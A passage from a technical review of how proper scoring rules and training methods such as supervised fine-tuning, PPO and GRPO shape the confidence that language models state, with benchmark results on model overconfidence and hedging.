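Now suppose the model can tell the 60% questions from the 98% questions, but it can only move its two stated numbers up or down together, keeping them exactly 30 percentage points apart. The true rates are 38 points apart, so at least one stated number has to be wrong.

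If the lower number is a, the higher one is a + 0.30. With equal numbers of each type of question, the Brier score is best at the a that minimizes

(a − 0.60)² + (a + 0.30 − 0.98)².

The minimum is at a = 0.64, so the model states 64% and 94%. It overstates the lower rate and understates the higher one, each by four points.

For a general rule, the best compromise is where the two slopes cancel:

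(a − 0.60)·w(a) = (0.68 − a)·w(a + 0.30).

Each side is an error multiplied by the weight at the stated number. Unlike in the averaging example, the model now states two different numbers, so the weights can differ and do not cancel. At the Brier compromise, the log weight is about 4.3 at 64% and 17.7 at 94%. Raising both numbers therefore reduces the expected log loss, until the model states about 67% and 97%. The error grows to seven points on the harder questions and shrinks to one point on the easier ones. The spherical weights instead lower both numbers, to about 63% and 93%.

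Neither compromise is better for everyone. An editor who prints answers with a stated confidence of at least 95% and checks the rest does better with the log-trained numbers. She prints the answers that are right 98% of the time, whereas with the Brier-trained model's stated confidence of 94% she would check them all. An editor with a threshold of 65% does better with the Brier-trained numbers. She correctly checks the harder answers because their stated confidence is 64%, whereas at the log-trained model's 67% she would print them.

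Statisticians have long known this problem from linear models, and Buja and colleagues show how choosing the weight can help. They use an artificial example from Hand and Vinciotti (2003). Each case is a point in a square, and its probability of a positive outcome is its angle, measured from one corner, divided by 90 degrees. The points with a 50% probability lie on the diagonal, and those with a 30% probability lie on a line at 27 degrees.

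A linear logistic model's lines for different thresholds are always parallel, so it can't get both of these boundaries right. Buja and colleagues simulated 4,000 points and fitted such a model with the log loss. Its line for a 30% threshold was nearly parallel to the true 50% line. When they fitted the same kind of model with a weight concentrated around 0.3, its 30% line came close to the true 30% line.

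They also tested the idea on the diabetes records, using a linear model and 724 patients. They split the data at random 400 times, fitting the model to 80% of the patients and testing it on the other 20%. They used the log loss for half of the splits and a Beta weight with a mean of 0.9 for the other half. At a threshold of 0.95, the Beta weight reduced the cost of misclassification by more than random reshuffling of the results would explain. The improvement was borderline at 0.90, and at 0.50 the Beta weight did slightly worse than the log loss.

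Buja and colleagues warn that the log weight may not be a good choice for someone with an extreme threshold, even though it is large at both ends of the scale. A restricted model fitted to do well at both ends at once can do badly at both. A weight concentrated at one end avoids that conflict but sacrifices accuracy on the rest of the scale.

They expect tailoring to help most with models that cannot match the true probabilities, such as linear models, and less with flexible ones. They explain boosting's success the same way. Boosting usually builds very flexible models, so its heavy weight on extreme probabilities does little harm.

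A large language model is much more flexible than a linear one, so with enough training this kind of compromise should matter less. But it still uses the same parameters for every question, and training may stop long before it has fitted them all. Turtel and colleagues, for example, trained each of their models for 200 steps.

### When the model has only a few numbers to choose from

A model may also have the right probability but no way to state it. Suppose it can write 90% or 99%, but nothing in between. Tan and colleagues prove that under a proper rule, the best choice from a finite list is one of the two values on either side of the true probability. The weight determines which of the two is best, and it may not be the closer one.

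Let the two available numbers be a and b, with a below b. Moving from a to b changes the expected loss by the integral of (t − p)w(t) from a to b. The two reports are equally good when this integral is zero, which happens at

p = ∫ from a to b of t·w(t) dt ÷ ∫ from a to b of w(t) dt.

This is the average threshold between a and b, weighted by w. The Brier score has a constant weight, so the average is the midpoint, and the model should switch from stating 90% to stating 99% when its true success rate passes 94.5%. The log score's weight is larger near 99%, which raises the switch point to about 96.0%. Under the spherical score, the switch point is about 94.3%.

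A model with a true success rate of 95.5% should therefore write 99% under the Brier score and 90% under the log score. Both versions of the model have the same underlying estimate, but someone comparing their answers might conclude that training on the log score had made the model more cautious.

The effect is larger if the list includes 100%. With only 90% and 100% available, a model scored by the Brier rule should switch from 90% to 100% when its confidence reaches 95%. Under the log score, it should write 100% only if it is certain, because a wrong answer at 100% has an infinite loss. If the scorer treats 100% as 99.9%, a limit that Turtel and colleagues set on all their forecasts, the model should switch at about 97.8%.

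A finer list makes the effect almost disappear. Tan and colleagues let their models choose a whole number from 0 to 100, then convert it to one of 101 evenly spaced probabilities between 0 and 1. Even between the top two values, the log score moves the switching point less than a tenth of a percentage point from the midpoint. A coarse list can therefore explain differences between rules only if the model uses far fewer numbers than the format allows.

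### When the stated number is noisy

A language model usually samples its text at random, so it can state a different confidence each time it answers the same question. Suppose this confidence has mean m and variance σ², and that training can move m but can't reduce σ². The best m then depends on the scoring rule.

Write the stated number as m + ε, where ε is the random error and has a mean of zero. At the best m, the average slope of the expected loss is zero:

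average of (m + ε − p)·w(m + ε) = 0.

For small errors, w(m + ε) is about w(p) + (m + ε − p)w′(p), where w′ is the slope of the weight. Substituting this and keeping only the largest terms gives (m − p)w(p) + σ²w′(p) = 0, so

m − p ≈ −σ²·w′(p)/w(p).

The best average, m, moves away from the side where the weight rises. The Brier weight is constant, so m = p no matter how large the noise is. The log weight rises toward both ends of the scale, so m moves toward the middle, while the spherical weight falls toward both ends, so m moves toward the nearer end.

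If a model's true success rate is 90% and its stated confidence has noise with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the average stated confidence that scores best is 90% under the Brier score, about 89.2% under the log score and about 90.3% under the spherical score. If the true rate is 10%, the log and spherical shifts reverse direction, giving best averages of about 10.8% and 9.7%.

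The log score favours the lower average because it penalises overstating a true 90% more than understating it by the same amount. Stating 93% has a regret of 0.0062, while stating 87% has a regret of 0.0043. Lowering the average makes the overstatements smaller and the understatements larger, which reduces the overall regret up to a point.

Machete proves the general pattern for pairs of reports that miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions. The log score gives the better expected result to the report with more uncertainty, the spherical score favours the one with less, and the Brier score treats them equally. Under the log score, an underconfident report can even have less regret than an overconfident one that is closer to the truth. When the true probability is 95%, stating 87% has a regret of 0.036, compared with 0.041 for stating 99%. Machete stresses that this does not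 justify dishonesty. A forecaster still does best by stating an honest judgement, and the asymmetry matters only when that judgement is wrong.

The incentive to shift the average is also weak compared with the loss from the noise itself. If the model in the 90% example states 87% half the time and 93% half the time, the noise lowers its expected log score by about 0.0052. Moving the average to its best position recovers only about 7% of that loss. A model that learned to give the same number every time would gain far more and would no longer benefit from shifting its average. The calculation describes only where training would eventually settle. During training, the rule also affects the size of the learning signal, which can produce differences between models even without this noise.

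### When the weight is tilted to one side

The log, Brier and spherical weights are symmetric about 50%, so none of them consistently favours low probabilities over high ones. A weight that rises across the whole range from 0 to 1 favours low ones, because it penalises overstating any probability more than understating it by the same amount.

To see this, compare the reports p + d and p − d. Their regrets are

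- for overstating: ∫ from 0 to d of s·w(p + s) ds
- for understating: ∫ from 0 to d of s·w(p − s) ds.

The first integral has the larger weight at every distance s from the truth, so it is larger. For small d, the difference is about ⅔w′(p)d³. This shrinks faster than the regrets, which are proportional to d², so the asymmetry matters little for small errors and more for large ones. If the weight instead decreases as the probability goes from 0 to 1, understating produces the larger regret.

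The Brier-log hybrid from the abstention quiz has the rising weight 1/(1 − t). If the true success rate is 50%, stating 70% has a regret of 0.055, while stating 30% has a regret of 0.032. The rule is still strictly proper, so a model that is free to state 50% does best by stating it. This asymmetry affects the report only when something makes errors unavoidable, such as limited flexibility, a coarse list of numbers or noise. If the stated number varies around its average with a standard deviation of ten points, the best average for a true rate of 50% is about 48%.

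The tilt also shifts reports differently from the log score. With noise of three points, the log score lowers the best average report for a true probability of 90% to 89.2% and raises it for a true 20% to about 20.3%. That means underconfidence in the answer to the easy question and slight overconfidence in the answer to the hard one. The hybrid lowers both averages, to about 89.1% and 19.9%, which is underconfidence on both questions.

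A tilt makes sense for answer confidence, where overconfidence and underconfidence are different kinds of mistake. Tan and colleagues suggest that tilted rewards may be useful when a model has limited capacity or is difficult to train. A tilt makes less sense for general event forecasts, where its direction would depend on the question's wording.

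## How does a scoring rule become a training signal?

A language model has a probability of writing each possible confidence number, and training can change only those probabilities. The calculations so far have simplified this by treating the stated confidence as a quantity that training can raise or lower directly. Supervised training applies the scoring rule to every number the model might have written. In reinforcement learning, the model writes one number, and training makes that number more or less likely depending on the reward it receives.

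### Scoring every number the model might write

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the supervised route. Their prompt asks for an answer followed by "Confidence:" and a percentage. A checker marks the answer right (y = 1) or wrong (y = 0). At the point where the percentage comes next, the model has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. ConfTuner picks out the tokens for 0 to 100 and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. If πᵢ is the rescaled probability of the number i, and N = 100, the loss is

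ℓ = Σ πᵢ(y − i/N)².

Li and colleagues call this the tokenized Brier score. It is the average Brier loss the model would receive if it drew its number at random from its own probabilities.

The model gets the lowest expected loss by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true success rate p. The expected Brier loss for writing i is (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p), and the tokenized score averages these losses, weighting each by πᵢ, the model's probability of writing i. An average is lowest when all the weight is on its smallest term. If p is 66.7%, the smallest term is the loss for writing 67.

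The loss penalises noise as well as a wrong average. If the true rate is 70%, a model that writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half has the right average but a regret of 0.01. The theorem also relies on the Brier score's constant weight, which makes the best number to state switch from one to its neighbour exactly halfway between them.

Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning, and tested them on that dataset and four others.

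| Model | ECE on HotpotQA | Average ECE, five datasets | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

Training used 2,000 questions, with one response to each, and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. The Llama model's average ECE was 0.177 when it stated its confidence before answering and 0.108 when it answered first, so the text of the answer seems to help the model judge it. Accuracy fell slightly in some cases, for example from 36.2% to 33.2% for Llama on HotpotQA.

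The theorem describes the best possible outcome, and Qwen stayed far from it even on the dataset it trained on. Qwen and Ministral used a scale from 0 to 9, but rounding to that scale adds at most about six percentage points of error, so it can't explain an error of 0.421.

### Scoring only the number it does write

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on trivia questions. The model first writes an answer, which then stays fixed, and writes its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. This confidence is converted to a probability p. The reward is the log score, ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A response in the wrong format gets −3.

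The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a second network to predict the reward. If the reward is higher than predicted, the model becomes more likely to state the confidence it gave, and otherwise it becomes less likely to. The update applies only to the confidence, so the model can't improve its score by changing its answer. By contrast, Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, trains the answer and the confidence together.

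ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A separate classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a slightly lower ECE (0.019) but also a lower AUROC (0.82). ECE fell less on other models, from 0.362 to 0.130 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.321 to 0.092 on Gemma-2-9B.

Some of the trained Llama model's improvement extended to questions unlike its training questions. On medical exam questions, its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, ECE did not improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

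For a fixed question and answer, supervised training and reinforcement learning with the Brier score have the same average update. The update to the logit for number i is proportional to πᵢ, the probability the model gives i, multiplied by how much better i scores than the model's average. Supervised training computes this for all the numbers at once, while reinforcement learning estimates it from the few it samples. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) choose supervised training in *Narrow Decision Models* because, where labels are known, it reaches the same optimum without the sampling variance.

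Training can still work despite that variance. *SanSi* (2026) studies a model that assigns probabilities to listed options, and compares supervised training with a sampled reward whose expected gradient follows the Brier score. Across three runs, the expected calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with the sampled reward, and 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with supervised training. Accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

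Reinforcement learning can also train the steps that come before the stated probability, such as search, which a loss on that number alone would not train. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to search dated news articles, reason about them and forecast events. To test forecasting separately from search, they gave the original and trained models the same articles, and the trained model's Brier loss was about 0.06 lower. They then tested search by giving several models the articles that each version had found. Every model's Brier loss was 0.011 to 0.016 lower with the trained version's articles.

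### How the weight enters the update

Suppose the model's sampled numbers lie close to some confidence c. The reward then pushes that confidence up or down according to its slope:

- if the answer is right or the event happens: (1 − c)w(c)
- if not: −c·w(c).

Differentiating the two integrals that define the rule gives these pushes. At c = 90%, the upward push is 0.2 under the Brier score and 1.11 under the log score, and the downward push is 1.8 under the Brier score and 10 under the log score. The downward push is nine times the upward one under both rules, so they balance when favourable outcomes are nine times as common as unfavourable ones, which means p = 90%. In general, the average push is (p − c)w(c), which is the slope derived earlier with its sign reversed because the score is a reward here.

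Training with a proper scoring rule pushes stated confidence up when an answer is right and down when it is wrong. The ratio of these two pushes determines where the confidence settles, and their overall size determines how fast it gets there. For example, a stated confidence of 95% when the true probability is 70% is too high by 25 points, and so is 50% when the true probability is 25%. The Brier score corrects both errors with an average push of 0.5. The log score pushes the first about five times as hard as the second, while the spherical score pushes it less than half as hard. A short training run can therefore leave different errors uncorrected under different rules.

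Tan and colleagues' Overconfidence-k reward scheme is an example. Its average push simplifies to a constant times (p − c)/(1 + kc), so the same gap between p and c produces a weaker push at higher confidence. With k = 9, the push at a stated 90% is about a fifth as strong as the push at 10% for the same gap. The push is still zero only at c = p.

### Why log rewards need clipping

The log score for a wrong answer given with 100% confidence is negative infinity, so one such sample would make the average reward for its group or batch negative infinity too, and the update useless. Researchers therefore clip the confidence, replacing any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself. Turtel and colleagues use limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, which make the worst reward about −6.9. They set the reward for an unreadable response at −8, so that the model never gains by failing to give a number.

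Clipping makes the reward flat at the ends of the scale. A model that states 0.01% gets the same reward as one that states 0.1%, so training can't teach a model when to state one rather than the other. Clipping also reduces the penalty for extreme errors compared with the unclipped log score.

On a coarse scale, clipping affects only the end points. Bani-Harouni and colleagues use the same limits, so a 10 counts as 99.9% and a 9 as 90%. As worked out earlier, the model should then write 10 only if its success rate is above about 97.8%. Their printed formula for wrong answers would give minus infinity at 100%, but they describe clipping the confidence at both ends in the text.

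A similar repair breaks properness. A programmer might put a floor under the reward instead of clipping the stated probability, using ln(0.001) whenever the outcome had a lower stated probability. Ye and colleagues show that this rule rewards false certainty. If an event has a true probability of 0.05%, stating 0% earns the same reward as stating the truth when the event happens, because the floor applies to both, and slightly more when it doesn't. Stating zero has a better expected reward than stating the truth for true probabilities up to about 0.27%. The gain is tiny, but a model that has learned to write 0% will be penalized heavily if someone later scores it without the floor and the event happens.

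### Numbers that never come up

Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only the numbers that the model samples. If a model always writes 80%, 90% or 95% for questions it gets right 40% of the time, 80% earns the highest average reward of the three, but training can't directly reinforce 40%, which would score better still.

The more samples a run draws, the rarer a number can be before this matters. Turtel and colleagues train for 200 steps with 32 questions per step and eight samples per question, so a run produces about 51,000 forecasts. A number that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving will come up about 50 times, while a one-in-a-million number probably won't come up at all.

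Supervised training scores every number on every question, so it doesn't depend on which numbers the model happens to sample. But its push on each number is still proportional to πᵢ, the probability the model gives that number, so an extremely unlikely number gets an extremely small push. Either method may still make such a number more likely indirectly, because all the numbers share the model's parameters. For example, learning to prefer 80% to 95% could also make 70% more likely.

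### Dividing by the group's spread

Many recent studies replace PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no second network. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of responses in the group, and leaves its direction unchanged. With eight responses, the expected update is seven eighths of its full size.

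Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In event forecasting this breaks the balance between the upward and downward pushes, because every response in the group faces the same outcome. If the event happens, the rewards in the group vary in proportion to the slope (1 − c)w(c), and so does their standard deviation. Dividing one by the other cancels the slope. If the event doesn't happen, the same division cancels c·w(c). What remains is an upward push and a downward push of equal size, with an average proportional to

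p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The stated confidence c no longer appears in the expression, so the confidence no longer settles at p. It rises towards the top of the scale if p is above one half and falls towards the bottom if p is below. The weight is also gone from the expression, so every smooth proper rule behaves like the improper linear score that Fang and colleagues tested.

The table shows this for three forecasts of an event with a true probability of 70%, scored by the Brier rule.

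| Stated | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if not | Average | Average after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | −0.0121 | +0.0279 | −0.0001 | −0.50 |
| 70% | +0.0003 | +0.0003 | **+0.0003** | +0.02 |
| 72% | +0.0119 | −0.0281 | −0.0001 | **+0.48** |

Before the division, the true probability has the highest average advantage. Afterwards, the highest forecast does.

With only two responses in a group, the cancellation is exact. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The forecast closer to the outcome therefore wins, no matter how far apart the two forecasts are.

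Ye and colleagues show that, with larger groups, the division replaces the true probability p with a distorted target whose odds are p/σ₁ to (1 − p)/σ₀. Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards when the event happens and when it doesn't. When the forecasts are close together around c, the target's odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's stated odds, c/(1 − c). A model that correctly states 70% therefore gets a target of about 84%, and once it states 84%, the target rises to about 93%.

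### The experiments on normalisation

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the division on simulated data and on a biology experiment, with the log score as the reward in both. The simulation had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, it used a table that gave, for each category, the probability of writing each value from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01.

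Under standard GRPO, the model ended up stating 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it. The resulting ECE was 0.239, close to the expected 0.25, which is the average distance between a rate drawn evenly from 0 to 1 and the nearer end of that range.

The biology experiment trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in human cells. The model stated a percentage from 1 to 99. Half the cases in the dataset were positive.

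| Algorithm | ECE, simulation | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The accuracy column counts a forecast as correct if it is on the right side of 50%, so a team that monitored only accuracy would miss the damage.

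The gene figure probably overstates the harm in a carefully monitored run. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four algorithms at the same late checkpoint to see where GRPO was heading, although validation reward under standard GRPO had begun to fall early in training. Stopping earlier would have limited the drift.

Ye and colleagues found the same problem in GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it with and without the division, under both the Brier and log scores. The division made both scores progressively worse, whichever one served as the reward, and left accuracy about the same. Most of the decline came from poorer calibration, with forecasts too close to the extremes. They caution that when a question has more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

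Turtel and colleagues leave out the division in their comparison of scoring rules. Keeping it would have cancelled the weights and removed much of the difference they set out to study.

### When each response has its own answer

When a model answers a question and states its confidence in the same response, a GRPO group may contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO divides all the rewards in the group by the same standard deviation, which scales the upward push on confidence from right answers and the downward push from wrong ones by the same factor. Within such a group, the two pushes therefore still balance when the stated confidence equals the true rate of right answers.

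How far the event argument applies depends on whether the responses share an outcome. It applies in full if a group contains several confidences for one fixed answer, as it would if someone ran the design of Bani-Harouni and colleagues with GRPO instead of PPO.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies small differences in confidence when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, because the rewards then differ only where the confidences do. On a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight are entirely right, and in those groups even small differences in confidence produce a strong push toward higher confidence. In a mixed group, most of the standard deviation comes from the gap between right and wrong answers. If seven of eight answers are right and all the confidences are within a few points of 90%, a two-point difference in confidence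 between two right answers changes the normalized reward by about 0.015 under the Brier score. In an entirely right group whose confidences have a standard deviation of two points, the same difference changes it by about 1.

The division could therefore still push confidence too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones. Neither Bereket and Leskovec nor Ye and colleagues tested this case, so the size of the effect is unknown.

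Groups with an uneven split of right and wrong answers get extra influence on training even when the reward ignores confidence. *Cord* (2026) gives a formula for a version of GRPO with rewards of 1 and 0. Under this formula, a lone right answer among eight gets about 2.6 times the advantage of a right answer in an evenly split group. If all eight answers get the same reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero, and dividing by it leaves the advantage undefined.

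Discarding the unanimous groups causes a different error. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that keeping only mixed groups biases the estimated advantages, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. If a model is right 90% of the time and answers each question four times, only 71% of the answers in the mixed groups are right, so a model trained on those groups alone would learn to state 71% confidence instead of 90%.

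### Staying close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. The penalty helps to keep the text fluent, but it also moves the best confidence away from the truth. With a penalty of strength β, the best probability of writing c is proportional to

π₀(c)·exp(R(c)/β),

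where π₀(c) is the starting model's probability of writing c and R(c) is the expected reward. Instead of putting all its probability on the best number, the model keeps a spread of numbers, weighted towards those it wrote before training.

Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of questions right, but its confidences start out centred on 90%, with a standard deviation of five points. Under the Brier score with a penalty of 0.001, the best average confidence is about 65%. With a penalty of 0.01, it is about 80%.

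The threshold weight now also affects the optimum. A larger weight penalizes errors more, so the starting model has less influence. Under the log score, the smaller penalty leaves the average at about 63% instead of 65%. Multiplying the whole reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the rule's arbitrary scale matters too.

Turtel and colleagues omit the penalty for this reason. But a weak penalty can be compatible with good calibration. Bereket and Leskovec used a penalty of 0.001 in all their gene experiments, and the three algorithms without the division were still well calibrated.

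Removing every such constraint can cause other problems. Li and colleagues added a term to ConfTuner's loss that keeps the model's text close to the original. For Llama, it lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.072 to 0.041, which they attribute mainly to fewer missing confidences and less repetitive text. But it raised the ECE from 0.103 to 0.180 for Ministral and from 0.421 to 0.436 for Qwen.

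## Do models hedge or overclaim before they are trained on a scoring rule?

Models do both, depending on the task. When asked how confident they are in an answer, they heavily overclaim on questions they usually get wrong, but at least one of the best models understates its confidence on questions it usually gets right. Some researchers report that models hedge when forecasting events, but part of their evidence has another explanation. The starting point matters when comparing scoring rules, because training that lowers stated confidence by ten points helps a model that overclaims but harms one that is too cautious.

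### Confidence in answers

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, summarise the early findings. Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that simply asking a model for a probability could give a useful estimate. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that the stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models did better.

To test newer models, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter need precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest ask about details that are "unknowable" to anyone who wasn't there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered every question three times, giving a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. A human volunteer answered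 the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

| | Accuracy | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
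| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word questions, and nearly all its stated values were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, where the best models tended to state 25% but were right more often than that. The prompt may have contributed, since it defined 25 as a random guess among four options.

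Five of the 15 models had a Brier loss above 0.1875, the expected loss of someone who guesses at random and states 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use this as their baseline, but it is misleading for models that know more than a guesser. A fairer baseline is the loss a model would get by stating its own overall accuracy on every question. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67.3% of the time, which gives a baseline of 0.220. Its actual loss was lower, at 0.191, so its confidence carries some information about which of its answers are right. Flash-Lite's loss of 0.367 was still worse than its baseline of 0.247.

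Harder questions give a very different picture. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, and Scale AI, which publishes the results, computes a calibration error from each model's own stated confidence. This error is a root mean square, so large gaps between confidence and accuracy count for more than they do in the ECE. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026:

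| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% |

The error has no sign, but a model that is right 4.4% of the time can only reach an error of 80% by overclaiming.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview appear in both tables, with calibration errors below 9 points on ConfidenceBench and about 50 points on the exam. The different error formulas can't explain the whole gap, because an ECE of 0.086 can't correspond to a root-mean-square error above 0.29 in the same bins. Prompts and reasoning settings may account for some of it, but the simplest explanation is that the tests differ in difficulty. If a model's stated confidence falls by less than its success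 rate as questions get harder, it can be underconfident on an easy test and overconfident on a hard one.

Errors in the answer key may also inflate the exam figures, because a confident right answer counts as overconfidence when the key is wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's team partly replicated this finding.

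### Is the overclaiming worst at high stated values?

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report figures for separate parts of the probability scale. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then spent almost three weeks trying to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13 problems because they were already solved or had faulty wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and a computer program checked its proofs.

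| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 48 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 57 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 55 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90 points |

The gap is between 45 and 57 points in every row except the last, which contains a single problem, so the overclaiming was about as large at 55% as at 85%. The stated probabilities still had some value as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. But their Brier loss was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every problem would have given.

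The gap is probably larger because the model listed only problems that it rated at 50% or more. Random errors in its ratings would put some overrated problems on the list and keep some underrated ones off. The model also had to state its confidence before doing the work, which is harder than judging a finished answer. The study shows severe overclaiming on hard problems, but it can't show what the model does when its confidence is below 50%.

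Some measures of overconfidence include only predictions stated with high confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which introduces a benchmark based on prediction markets, defines an "overconfidence rate" as the share of predictions above a chosen confidence level that are wrong. Even a calibrated model gets some of these predictions wrong, so the rate indicates overconfidence only when it exceeds the error rate implied by the model's stated confidence.

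### How few numbers models use

Prompted models also leave most of the confidence scale unused. In the Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence. On the 872 reviews in the standard SST-2 test, the model used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It stated 95% for more than half of its answers.

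Across four datasets, the five most common values made up an average of 92% of the confidences Qwen stated and 96% of those Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated. When the models reasoned first, these shares fell only to 89% and 90%. Answers also stayed concentrated on a scale from 0 to 9, where Qwen used seven values on SST-2, mostly 8 and 9.

Gaps between the confidence levels a model states limit how finely users can filter its answers. Someone who accepts Qwen's labels only above a threshold gets the same labels at 76% as at 85%, because the model never states a confidence in between. On SST-2, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because the next available threshold removed many more labels at once.

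The harm from stating the same confidence for a block of answers depends on how much their true success rates differ. Suppose that half the answers a model states at 95% have a true success rate of 90% and the other half have a rate of 99%. An editor with a threshold of t = 96% checks all of them. If printing a wrong answer unchecked counts as a loss of t and checking a correct one as a loss of 1 − t, her expected loss is 0.038 per answer. If the model had stated 90% and 99% separately, she would have printed the second half unchecked, and her expected loss would have been 0.023. Editors with thresholds below 90% lose nothing from the shared figure, since they would print both halves anyway.

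Clustering and overconfidence are separate faults. Merdjanovska and colleagues also computed a finer-grained confidence by weighting each possible digit by the probability the model gave it. This produced 630 different values on SST-2 and let a user reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the labels. But the average ECE over the four datasets fell only from 0.235 to 0.234.

The finer values also show that the model gives some probability to numbers it doesn't write. Merdjanovska and colleagues normally took the model's most probable text. Reinforcement learning samples at random, so it would produce more than these eight numbers.

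### Forecasts of events

The strongest claim that models hedge comes from Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They write that models often forecast 60% when the true probability is 85%, and suspect that training on human ratings is the cause. Their evidence is two forecasts by OpenAI's model o3 and a statistical test.

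In the first forecast, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but it had risen in about 61% of earlier months, so 60% is a reasonable forecast for someone who knows little else. The second forecast is a clearer case of hedging. Asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month, o3 wrote that it was lowering its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. If the true probability is close to 98%, that change worsens the expected Brier score by at most a few ten-thousandths.

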